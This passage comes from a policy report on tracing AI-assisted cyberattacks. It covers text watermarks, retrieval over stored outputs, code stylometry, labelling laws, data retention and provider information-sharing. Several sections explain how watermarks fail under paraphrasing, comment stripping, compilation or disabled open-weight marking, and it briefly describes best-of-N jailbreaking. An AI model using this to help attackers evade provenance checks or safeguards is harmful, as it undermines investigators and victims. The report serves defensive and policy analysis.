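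Even the higher score is not conclusive if investigators check enough texts, because about 140 in every 10 million unmarked texts would reach it. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that z-scores produce more false positives in practice than the theory predicts, so a court should ask for error rates measured on real documents.

### Code, short messages and rewritten text

The count of 108 is realistic for code, where the model has few choices. After "import numpy as", nearly every programmer writes "np". The model will write "np" whether or not it is on the favoured list, because a small bonus for other tokens isn't enough to change the result. *SSG* (2026) describes the same problem when a model has a few likely tokens and they all fall on the same side of the split.

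A weak watermark can still be detected if the text is long enough. With g at 0.5, a text in which 65% of tokens are favoured reaches a z-score of 4 after about 180 tokens. At 54%, the rate in the code example, it takes 2,500 tokens, which is longer than many attack scripts.

Rewriting also weakens the mark. If someone replaced half of the 200 tokens in the first example, the new half would contain about 50 favoured tokens and the old half would contain about 65. The total of 115 gives a z-score of only 2.1. The real score would probably be lower, because each replaced token also changes the list for the token after it.

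Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, found that existing watermarks for code became much less effective when someone removed the comments, which doesn't affect how the program runs. Their method uses a list of cue words to find the parts of a program where the model has more choice, and puts the watermark there. They report better detection than three earlier methods on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. Attack tools are often longer than these tasks and handled by more people, so the result may not hold for them.

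### A watermark with an account number

The Kirchenbauer mark is either present or absent and carries no message. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls this kind of mark a zero-bit watermark. A provider could instead try to write an account number into the text, which would identify the account that generated it, the fact investigators care about most.

Giving each of 10 million accounts a unique number takes 24 bits. In a simple design, the software would divide the text into 24 stretches, one for each bit. In each stretch, it would favour one half of the vocabulary to write a 1 or the other half to write a 0. If each stretch had 100 tokens and the model chose from the intended half 65% of the time, the detector would read the whole number correctly about 97% of the time. If the model chose from the intended half only 54% of the time, the detector would succeed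 about once in 300 attempts. Better designs need less text, but an account number always needs more text than a yes or no.

When the detector failed, it could identify a customer who had nothing to do with the attack. If the attacker had used a stolen API key, even a correct number would lead to the key's owner. Such a watermark would also let anyone with its key identify anonymous authors who used a chatbot to polish their writing, including whistleblowers and dissidents. Anyone who stole the watermark key could forge another customer's number.

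That seems too great a drawback for a mark that works worst on code. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), its watermark contains no information about the user, organisation or conversation.

### Which providers mark text in 2026

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. The model picks at random among suitable words, but a secret key and the preceding few words determine each draw, so no word has a permanent advantage. Someone with the key can check whether a text's words match those draws. Code generally carries less of the watermark, though comments and other arbitrary wording can hold some.

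According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers output from Claude's apps, its API and Claude Code worldwide, and from Claude models sold through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Current models support it, and some older ones do too, but less reliably under certain settings. Anthropic announced the watermark in August 2026 as a feature of future models, so text from the Mexican breach the previous winter would not contain it.

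Google watermarks text from the Gemini app, according to the proofreading company Vappingo. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, one poster corrected their earlier answer and confirmed that text from the API is watermarked too. Investigators who relied on the first answer would have misinterpreted a test that found no watermark.

OpenAI began extending its marking to text in the EU on 5 October, according to an update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Vappingo reports that the watermark, called textGrain, covers eligible output from ChatGPT and Codex, and that API customers can turn it on. An attacker has no reason to turn it on, so the output from sorting the stolen Mexican data, reportedly done with GPT-4.1, would probably carry no mark even if it were produced today.

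A provider's detector detects only that provider's mark. Anthropic's can indicate that Claude probably processed a text, but not that Claude wrote it, because Claude also marks text it translates or heavily edits. A negative result doesn't rule out Claude or any other model.

A watermark could still expose a reseller relay that misstates which model it uses. As described earlier, Moonshot presented Claude's answers as coming from Kimi. If it did the same today with a watermarked Claude model, investigators could test a long enough answer and learn that Anthropic might hold records of the request.

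### Signed metadata and marks in images and audio

Pictures and audio are easier to mark, and they matter in attacks that depend on fake profiles or cloned voices. Providers use two main techniques. One is to attach a note to the file in a standard format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI providers. The company that made the image signs the note, so anyone can check where the image came from.

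However, taking a screenshot or changing the file format can remove the note, as OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI therefore also puts Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark into images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. Because the watermark is part of the image, it can survive some changes that destroy the note. OpenAI has also added it to supported audio since July 2026.

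By May 2026, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. Its adopters included the voice company ElevenLabs. People can check files for the mark in Gemini.

Investigators of the dating-app fraud could have used such checks on the personas' profile pictures. They might have learned from a match which image company to contact, but not which account to ask about. The note Claude attaches to files also doesn't identify the user, according to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*.

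### Searching a provider's stored outputs

If a provider has kept its models' outputs, it can search them for a file that investigators have recovered. A match can lead directly to an account. The search doesn't need a watermark, and it works on code as well as prose.

The easiest search is for an exact copy of a distinctive passage, such as an unusual comment in a script. The provider can also search for altered copies by comparing meaning. Krishna and colleagues proposed this method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Their system compares embeddings, much as BinaryShield does, and reports a probable match if the recovered text is close enough to a stored output.

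In a test with 15 million stored outputs, the method detected between 80% and 97% of paraphrased texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of texts written by people. A large provider would have far more outputs to search, so coincidental matches would be more likely.

Repeated rewriting reduces accuracy much further. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds can cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%. It notes that the rewriting may have changed the meaning of some texts, in which case they should not have matched.

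A match on code needs particular care because different people may receive very similar programs when they ask for the same thing, for example a program that lists open network ports. Investigators should therefore search for parts specific to the attack, such as the victim's server names.

Investigators should also check when each match occurred. After an attack, the victim's security team might paste the script into the same model to ask what it does, and the model might quote it in its answer. A search could then return the defenders' account along with the attacker's. The earliest match is usually the better lead, although the attacker might have taken the script from someone else who generated it.

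The search fails if the provider never stored the output or has deleted it, and attacks are often discovered weeks or months later. It also intrudes on every customer's conversations, though a provider can limit this by running the search itself and disclosing only confirmed matches. Investigators also need some idea of which provider to ask before a search can begin.

### Guessing the model from its style

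When a file has no identifying mark, its style can help investigators pick out the likely provider. Models tend to name variables, arrange functions and handle errors in characteristic ways. Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on code from known models and then use it to predict which one produced a new sample.

The published results look strong. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) cites a classifier that picked the correct model out of five more than 95% of the time. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) also found recognisable differences in code from four models in four programming languages. Its method separates features that depend on the task from those that depend on the model, which should reduce the risk that the classifier learns what each program does.

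An investigator can't assume that one of four or five models wrote the code. A classifier trained on five models will usually name one of them even if a sixth wrote it. *AICD Bench* (2026) argues that identifying individual models is becoming impractical as their number grows, and proposes identifying families of related models instead. Knowing the family may be enough for an investigator if one company runs all the models in it, but it helps much less if they are open-weight models that anyone can download.

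Models also learn from each other's outputs. The Chinese companies that used Claude's answers to copy its abilities may have copied some of its habits too. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) describes a related effect, where a model trained on watermarked text can retain traces of the watermark. An attacker's script may also combine code from two models and a public tool with the attacker's own code. Style is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which provider to ask first, but it is much too weak to justify accusing anyone.

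### What labelling laws require

Three major sets of labelling rules now apply. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to help the public recognise synthetic content, and none requires a label that names the user.

| Rules | Text | Source code | Information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Covered, but the EU code of practice exempts very short text | Outside the scope | No user identity required |
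| California AI Transparency Act | Not covered | Not covered | A unique identifier, but no user's name required |
| China's labelling measures | Covered | Not named in the definition | A provider name and content number in the hidden label |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking outputs, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines exclude source code, short strings of characters and output that only machines will read, which together make up much of what an attacker's coding agent produces.

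Translations are common in phishing, and law firms disagree about whether they are exempt from marking. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* lists them among the exclusions in the final guidelines, while Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists them as not exempt. Claude marks its translations despite this disagreement.

Providers can show that they comply with Article 50 by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The code requires a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens. For formats that can hold metadata, such as images and PDFs, it requires both a watermark and signed metadata. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, but DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list of 18 November. Companies that haven't signed must still comply, but can do so in other ways.

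Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code gives law enforcement free access to detectors without volume limits. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that investigators don't have to try each one in turn.

However, the code makes logging and fingerprinting outputs optional, although an earlier draft required them "where necessary". These are the measures that could connect a recovered script to an account. There are good reasons not to make every provider keep every output, but the choice shows that the EU rules are about labelling content rather than investigating crime.

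Privacy groups worry that labels could reveal too much. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the code's second draft did not address privacy in its main method of compliance, and argued that EU data protection law was not enough. The final code encourages signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of any extra metadata they add.

California's law covers AI services with more than one million monthly users and became operative on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). It applies to images, video and audio. Where feasible, the hidden label must contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier (Mayer Brown, 2025). These details would give investigators nearly everything they need to find the request in the provider's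 log, if the provider had recorded the identifier and kept the log. From January 2027, sites that host generative AI systems must not knowingly offer ones that omit these labels. Lawmakers were already considering changes to the law when it took effect, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

China has enforced its rules for labeling AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Sidley's *China Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) translates their scope as text, images, audio, video and "other information", so a regulator might argue that they also cover code. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy from it. An attacker would delete a visible disclaimer like this before sending a phishing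 email.

A logging requirement may be more useful to investigators. A Chinese provider can leave the visible label off content at a user's request, but must then keep relevant logs for at least six months, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). Asking for the visible label to be left off could therefore create a longer-lasting record of the person who asked.

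### Malware, scripts and phishing messages

Watermarks are least useful for compiled malware. A compiler turns the source code into machine instructions and discards the comments, which carry much of any watermark. The provider may have the original source in its log, but would have to match it to a program that looks completely different. Investigators could try compiling logged code that resembles the malware, or search the logs for text that survived compilation, such as error messages and server addresses.

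Scripts are more promising because attackers often run them as the model wrote them. If police recovered a long script from the engineering firm in the invented case, the best test would be to search the US provider's stored outputs for it. A watermark might help them choose which provider to ask, but only if most of the script were comments or other text that the model could have worded differently.

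A single phishing email is usually too short for a reliable result. If 60% of its 60 tokens were favoured, its z-score in the Kirchenbauer test would be only 1.5. Twenty different emails from the same campaign, with 1,200 tokens in total and the same share favoured, would score 6.9. Investigators can therefore learn more by testing a campaign's emails together, but they should remove repeated passages first, because twenty copies of a template contain no more evidence than one.

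Attackers also leave behind long texts in ordinary language, which are the best material for a watermark. In the OALABS case, the intruder had Claude write a report ranking victims by likely ransom. The session logs already identified the model, but if the researchers had found only the report, and Claude's output had been watermarked at the time, the watermark could have pointed them to Anthropic.

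Police still can't trace the output of two stages of the invented case to a model. The operator generates the extortion messages with an open-weight model on a rented server and can switch off any watermarking in the software that runs the model. The European provider's output is a sorted list of the firm's documents. The operator never sends this list to anyone, so police can't test it unless they seize the operator's machine.

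## How long may providers keep these records under retention and privacy law?

Companies often discover break-ins late, so whether investigators have any records left to search can depend on a provider's deletion schedule. Few laws require providers to keep AI conversations for a set period. Providers mostly choose the period themselves, and privacy law limits how long it can be.

### What providers keep

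The table shows the main retention periods in five providers' published policies. Mistral's policy took effect in November 2025 and DeepSeek's in February 2026. The other three policies describe practice in the second half of 2026.

| Provider | Consumer chats | Business and API use | With zero data retention | After a flag or violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | API logs: up to 30 days | No prompts or answers, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Longer, with no fixed limit |
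| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Saved chats: as for consumers. Fable and Mythos models: 30 days | No prompts or answers, unless flagged | Content up to 2 years, risk scores up to 7 |
| Google | 18 months by default, 72 hours if the user turns saving off | Gemini API: 55 days. Google Cloud: depends on model and contract | For some models and customers | Google Cloud: prompts up to 90 days |
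| Mistral | Until the user deletes the chat or account | API: 30 days | No prompts or answers for simple API calls | No separate period |
| DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | No separate period | None mentioned | As long as it takes to deal with the violation |

Consumer chats can last the longest, because the user decides when to delete them. ChatGPT conversations stay in the account until the user deletes them, and OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the same rule for Claude. An account may therefore hold years of an attacker's sessions, unless the attacker deleted them, in which case the provider will usually have erased each one within a month of its deletion.

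Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). It keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but disconnects them from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. An investigator might therefore find the right conversation among the reviewed chats but be unable to identify the user.

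API logs usually expire on a fixed schedule. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, while Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. In the invented case, the agent copied the firm's files on 14 September. If the firm noticed on 1 November, a 30-day log of the session would have expired on 14 October, but a 55-day log would still be available until 8 November.

Some real attacks took longer than 30 days to come to light. When Gambit outlined the Mexican breach on 24 February 2026, a 30-day log would have lost everything from before 25 January, including the start of the attack in December. In the OALABS case, at least 105 days passed between the theft of the Claude installation and the discovery of the intruder. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen keys for a month, so the first requests would have been expiring from a 30-day log as the last ones arrived.

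On Google Cloud, prompt logging depends on the customer's contract and the model. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers detect something suspicious, and customers with a separate master agreement are exempt by default. But for Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and several recent GPT models, it logs every prompt and answer and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. Google could therefore hold a full record of an attacker's Claude session but nothing from the same attacker's Gemini session.

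DeepSeek's *Privacy Policy* (2026) sets no fixed retention period. The company keeps account details, prompts and payment data for as long as the user has an account, and stores them in China.

Mistral keeps metadata much longer than content. Under Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), it keeps most API prompts and answers for 30 days, technical data about each connection for one year, and the customer's name for five years after the account closes. The two longer periods closely match what French law requires of hosting companies, and probably come from that law. If the European provider in the invented case followed this schedule, police who asked after six months could learn which account had connected and from where, but not which files it had uploaded.

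Providers can keep a record much longer if it has been flagged. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven. For the last five of those years, it could confirm that a session had looked dangerous but not what the session contained. OpenAI may keep data from banned accounts to protect its services from further abuse, but its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) doesn't specify for how long.

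### The dispute over zero data retention

Zero data retention is the hardest case for investigators, but only some customers can get it. ChatGPT's consumer plans have never had it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI and Mistral approve business customers individually. Mistral also limits it to API calls that need no stored data, which excludes uploaded files, agents and saved conversations. An attacker is more likely to benefit from an approved customer's agreement, by stealing that customer's key or using a service the customer runs.

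From 9 June 2026, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero data retention arrangements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). By default, no employee can read this material, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as after a flag. Each access goes into a log that they can't alter.

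Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one. In September, Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that "effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period of time." It applied the same argument to attacks spread over several sessions and accounts, and to stolen credentials, which a provider may notice only when a customer's traffic becomes abnormal.

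The detection studies by Brown and colleagues and by Isak and Dressman support part of this argument, since their detectors worked better on a user's history than on separate requests. But the studies don't show that 30 days is the right period, or that the provider has to be the one holding the history. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepted that some risks become visible only across interactions, but proposed leaving the content on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems would check it there and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert.

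Anthropic moved in the same direction in September, when it announced that customers will be able to store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and receive the alerts themselves. No Anthropic employee needs to review the alerts, so customers have to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, which suggests that Anthropic considers the risk acceptable for some customers, at least for a few months.

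When customers store the prompts themselves, investigators have to ask the customer for them. A bank whose API key was stolen will have the prompts and good reason to hand them over. But if the customer is the attacker, or a reseller that serves attackers, someone with a motive to destroy the prompts holds the only copy. OpenAI's alert would then be useful evidence that a certain kind of misuse took place, though it wouldn't show what the attacker typed.

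OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models to investigate severe risks, but it notifies the customer in writing first. The notice is fair to innocent customers, but it would give a customer involved in an attack time to stop before OpenAI starts retaining its data.

### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no fixed retention period. It requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to collect only what is necessary for that purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Prompts in a user's account are normally personal data about the user, and they can also contain data about other people. In the invented case, the stolen salary list is personal data about the firm's employees.

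The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Legitimate interest is one of the legal grounds for using personal data without consent, and Google relies on it to detect abuse of Gemini in Europe. A provider could justify keeping logs for 30 days by showing that its detectors need that much history, but ten years would be much harder to justify.

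In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help authorities prosecute crimes, because that is unrelated to its business. A legal duty could justify such collection. Without one, the European provider would need its own reason, such as protecting its service, to keep the operator's session.

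Users, including criminals, can ask a company to erase their data. The company can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or must keep it by law. If a user objects to the processing of their data for security, the company can continue if it has compelling reasons that outweigh the user's interests. Under its European policy, OpenAI also keeps a record of each erasure request. Investigators might be interested in the date of a request, especially if it came soon after a break-in.

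Under the GDPR, the firm's employees could ask the European provider to erase the stolen salary list, but this might destroy evidence against the thief. If they need the data for a legal claim, they can instead ask the provider to keep the list but restrict its use.

European regulators have less power over a company with no office in the EU. DeepSeek collects European users' data directly into China, with no EU company in between, according to IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. A user in Berlin may have a legal right to have their data erased but little means of enforcing it.

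### EU court rulings on storing everyone's data

A government that wants to make companies keep more data has to respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life and personal data. The Court of Justice has interpreted this requirement mainly in cases about phone and internet companies.

A 2006 directive had required those companies to store data on all their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The data showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they had said. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck the directive down. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but objected that the directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime, and put too few limits on police access.

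Some countries still had similar laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British rules, the Court held that member states may not require general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. It reasoned that such data, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and social circle, and that storing them could make people feel constantly watched. States may still require targeted retention to fight serious crime, such as retention limited to particular groups or places.

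The Court allowed more exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A state that faces a serious threat to national security may order general retention for a limited time. To fight serious crime, states may also require companies to store, for a limited time, the IP addresses from which all their customers connect. The Court treated these addresses differently because they may be the only way to identify someone who commits an offence online, and because they don't by themselves reveal whom that person contacted.

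A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, concerned a French authority that warned people suspected of illegally sharing music and films. The Court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight even minor offences, provided companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody can combine them into a detailed picture of a person's private life.

The Court does not appear to have ruled on AI prompts, but its reasoning probably extends to them. In 2020 it also rejected general retention of user data by hosting companies, which come under the GDPR rather than telecoms law. An AI provider is more like a hosting company than a phone company, and holds material that is at least as personal.

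A law that made providers store everyone's prompts would be harder to defend than the 2006 directive, which did not require companies to store content. The Court gave this as one reason in 2014 for finding that the directive left the essence of the right to private life intact. Prompts are content, and they are often intimate. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a warning from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology that people sometimes tell chatbots more than they would tell a search engine.

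The Court's main concern is how much the stored data reveal. A government might argue that storing a chatbot conversation is less intrusive than recording a phone call because the user isn't communicating with another person. That distinction could matter under telecoms law, but it seems a weak answer to the Court's concern.

A law limited to IP addresses and account identities would have a much better chance. But under the 2024 condition, AI providers would have to store addresses and prompts separately and control who could link them. This would be awkward because the most useful log entry contains both.

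As of December 2026, the EU had not replaced the 2006 directive. An expert group recommended in 2024 that new retention rules cover online services beyond telecoms, and the European Commission consulted the public in 2025 while preparing an impact assessment.

### Laws that require logs

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have the same duty. Six months would have been long enough to cover the gap in the OALABS case.

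However, the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They may never apply to a general chatbot, because the Act classifies systems largely by intended purpose, but they could apply to a chatbot sold for screening job applicants.

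China's Cybersecurity Law is broader, requiring network operators, a term that covers most online services, to keep logs of network operations and security incidents for at least six months. The law doesn't specify that these logs must include prompts, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid providers to unlawfully retain prompts or usage records that could identify a user. Investigators can therefore expect a Chinese provider to have connection records from the past six months, but can't assume it was legally required to keep the conversations.

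The United States has no general law requiring AI providers or other online companies to retain users' data. A 2011 bill in the House of Representatives would have required internet access companies to keep, for at least a year, a record of the IP addresses they assigned, but Congress never passed it. Companies do have narrower duties, such as reporting apparent child sexual abuse material, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero data retention.

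### The New York Times order

In a short-lived order on 13 May 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang required OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and had argued that chats deleted by users might contain evidence.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, and it did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. OpenAI stored the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

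OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and forced it to break its promise to delete chats within 30 days. Some users also objected, and at least one tried to join the case to protect his conversations, but Wang denied his request. A district judge upheld the order in June. The publishers and OpenAI later agreed to end it, and the duty to save new material stopped on 26 September.

OpenAI said in October that it was still storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025, and that the Times continued to demand this. The set probably starts in April because, when the order arrived, OpenAI had not yet erased the chats that users had deleted that month.

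The case shows that a large provider can suspend deletion for most of its users at short notice, and that police aren't the only people who may want the retained records. In a separate dispute, a judge in January 2026 upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. That sample came from logs that predated the preservation order, so OpenAI's ordinary records were enough to expose users' conversations in a lawsuit between other parties.

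### Choosing between retention designs

Investigators would get the most from blanket retention, in which a provider keeps everyone's content for a long time, because they wouldn't have to know in advance which accounts would matter. In the invented case, the European provider's sorting session looked like office work, so a provider that kept only suspicious material would have deleted it.

Longer retention would mainly harm people who have done nothing wrong, because their conversations would be available to thieves, litigants and governments for longer. Abdalla describes "reverse searches", in which authorities start with a prompt and ask a provider who typed it. A narrow search of this kind helped solve a US child-safety case in which the suspect had shared his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer. A government could use the same method to find everyone who had asked about a protest,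 and longer retention would let it search further back.

There is little evidence that blanket retention helps police solve more crimes. After Germany's Constitutional Court annulled the country's retention law in March 2010, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law found no sign that losing the data had reduced clear-up rates, the share of recorded crimes that police consider solved. Switzerland, which required retention, did not have consistently better rates than Germany. However, the German law had been in force only briefly, and overall rates could hide an improvement in a small category such as hacking.

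Narrower evidence better supports investigators' case for retention. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office studied reports of child abuse images in which an IP address was often the main lead. It estimated that requiring providers to keep IP addresses for two weeks would raise its success in identifying the connection's owner from about 40% to about 80%, and that much longer periods would add comparatively little. The office has an interest in that conclusion, and identifying the owner doesn't solve the case. A period that suits abuse reports could also be too short for hacking, because companies may take months to notice a break-in.

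Anthropic's approach of deleting most content quickly and keeping flagged content longer exposes fewer people. How much it helps investigators depends on whether the attack was flagged, and flags were rare in the OALABS logs. At the false-alarm rate in Isak and Dressman's test, a large provider would also keep conversations from hundreds of thousands of innocent users for up to two years.

Mistral keeps metadata much longer than content, so investigators can match addresses and identify accounts long after the prompts have been deleted. This protects privacy better than storing prompts for the same period, though a year of connection records can still reveal when someone works, sleeps and travels.

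Providers could keep account and connection records for a year, separately from the prompts, and delete most content after 30 to 60 days. They would keep flagged sessions longer only if a trained reviewer confirmed the suspicion. Many wrongly flagged users would then avoid having their conversations stored for two years, but a stranger would have read them.

Suppose the US provider in the invented case did this with a 30-day limit on content, and the firm found the break-in on 1 November. Police could still match the attacker's address in the firm's logs to an account at the provider. They could read the operator's instructions only if a reviewer had confirmed a flag. If the firm had noticed three weeks earlier, a preservation request could have saved the session even if nobody had flagged it.

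## What can providers share without a court order?

A preservation request only helps if police know which company to send it to. In the invented case, the firm's logs might lead them to the server in country C, but not to the European provider. They might find that provider sooner if the US provider warned other AI companies about the operator and one of them recognised the server address.

Providers voluntarily share information with each other, mainly to find the same actor on several services, and with police, security agencies or victims. In both cases, they usually share much less than a production order could obtain.

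| What a provider may send | Example from the invented case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical indicators | The operator's server address, the hash of a script | Unrelated people may share an address |
| Account identifiers | An email address, a username | They may be false or stolen |
| A summary | "This account copied files from an engineering firm" | The recipient can't check it against the log |
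| A conversation | The operator's prompts and the agent's commands | Companies seldom send it, because it exposes the user and often other people |

Anthropic published similar material about one of the ShinyHunters affiliates, including several aliases and a web domain that impersonated the French police. It also noted that a suspected Russian group had attacked hotel guests using a method Microsoft had described in July 2026. Investigators can learn from such a cross-reference that a second company may hold relevant records.

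### Channels in late 2026

The simplest channel is a direct notice from one company to another, such as Anthropic's warning to other providers about the dating-app studio GTG-15001. A notice can be fast and specific, but the sender has to know whom to contact.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main standing arrangement. In testimony to the US Congress, its director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These firms signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025.

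The agreement lets members share information about three things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards); threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking.

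This scope fits an attack on an AI company better than an attack on somebody else. If an operator tried to steal the US provider's model, the operator's server address would clearly be a threat indicator. The address less clearly qualifies if the operator uses the model to steal from an engineering firm, although the tricks used to get past the safeguards would still qualify.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include detecting threats and profiling the actors behind them but not helping a prosecutor. Police would therefore probably have to go to the company that supplied the information, which they would need to do anyway to get the original records.

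All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok, are not members. In *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), the Forum announced plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies. Chinese companies seem unlikely to be included. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). An attacker who splits work between Claude and DeepSeek benefits from this lack of sharing.

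The Forum reports that members have exchanged jailbreak collections and security vulnerabilities, and that this has improved their defences. Neither its February update nor its May brief gives the number of signals shared or accounts found, so outsiders can't judge how much the sharing helps to trace attackers.

Banking, healthcare and other industries have their own information sharing and analysis centres, where members exchange attackers' addresses and samples of malware. These centres could pass on a server address from an AI provider's log, but they developed before attackers used chatbots, and few of their members could do much with a suspicious prompt. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a similar centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It is unclear how far that plan has progressed.

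### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing their contents. A company may give content to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It may also disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property. The Act restricts metadata and subscriber data less, and lets companies give them to private parties, including competitors. It is unsettled how far the Act covers chatbots.

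In the invented case, the US provider could argue that it needed to disclose some prompts to stop the operator abusing its service. This argument is weaker if the provider has already banned the operator and only wants to help the engineering firm, since the exception protects the provider's property and not the firm's.

A second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) adds that the law gives companies antitrust and liability protection. Before sharing, they have to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to a threat. Providers could probably share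 the operator's server address and malicious commands, but they would have to remove the names in the stolen salary list.

Companies can't be sure how long this protection will last. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and Congress later extended it to 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on 3 February. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the lapses and short renewals made it hard for companies to plan.

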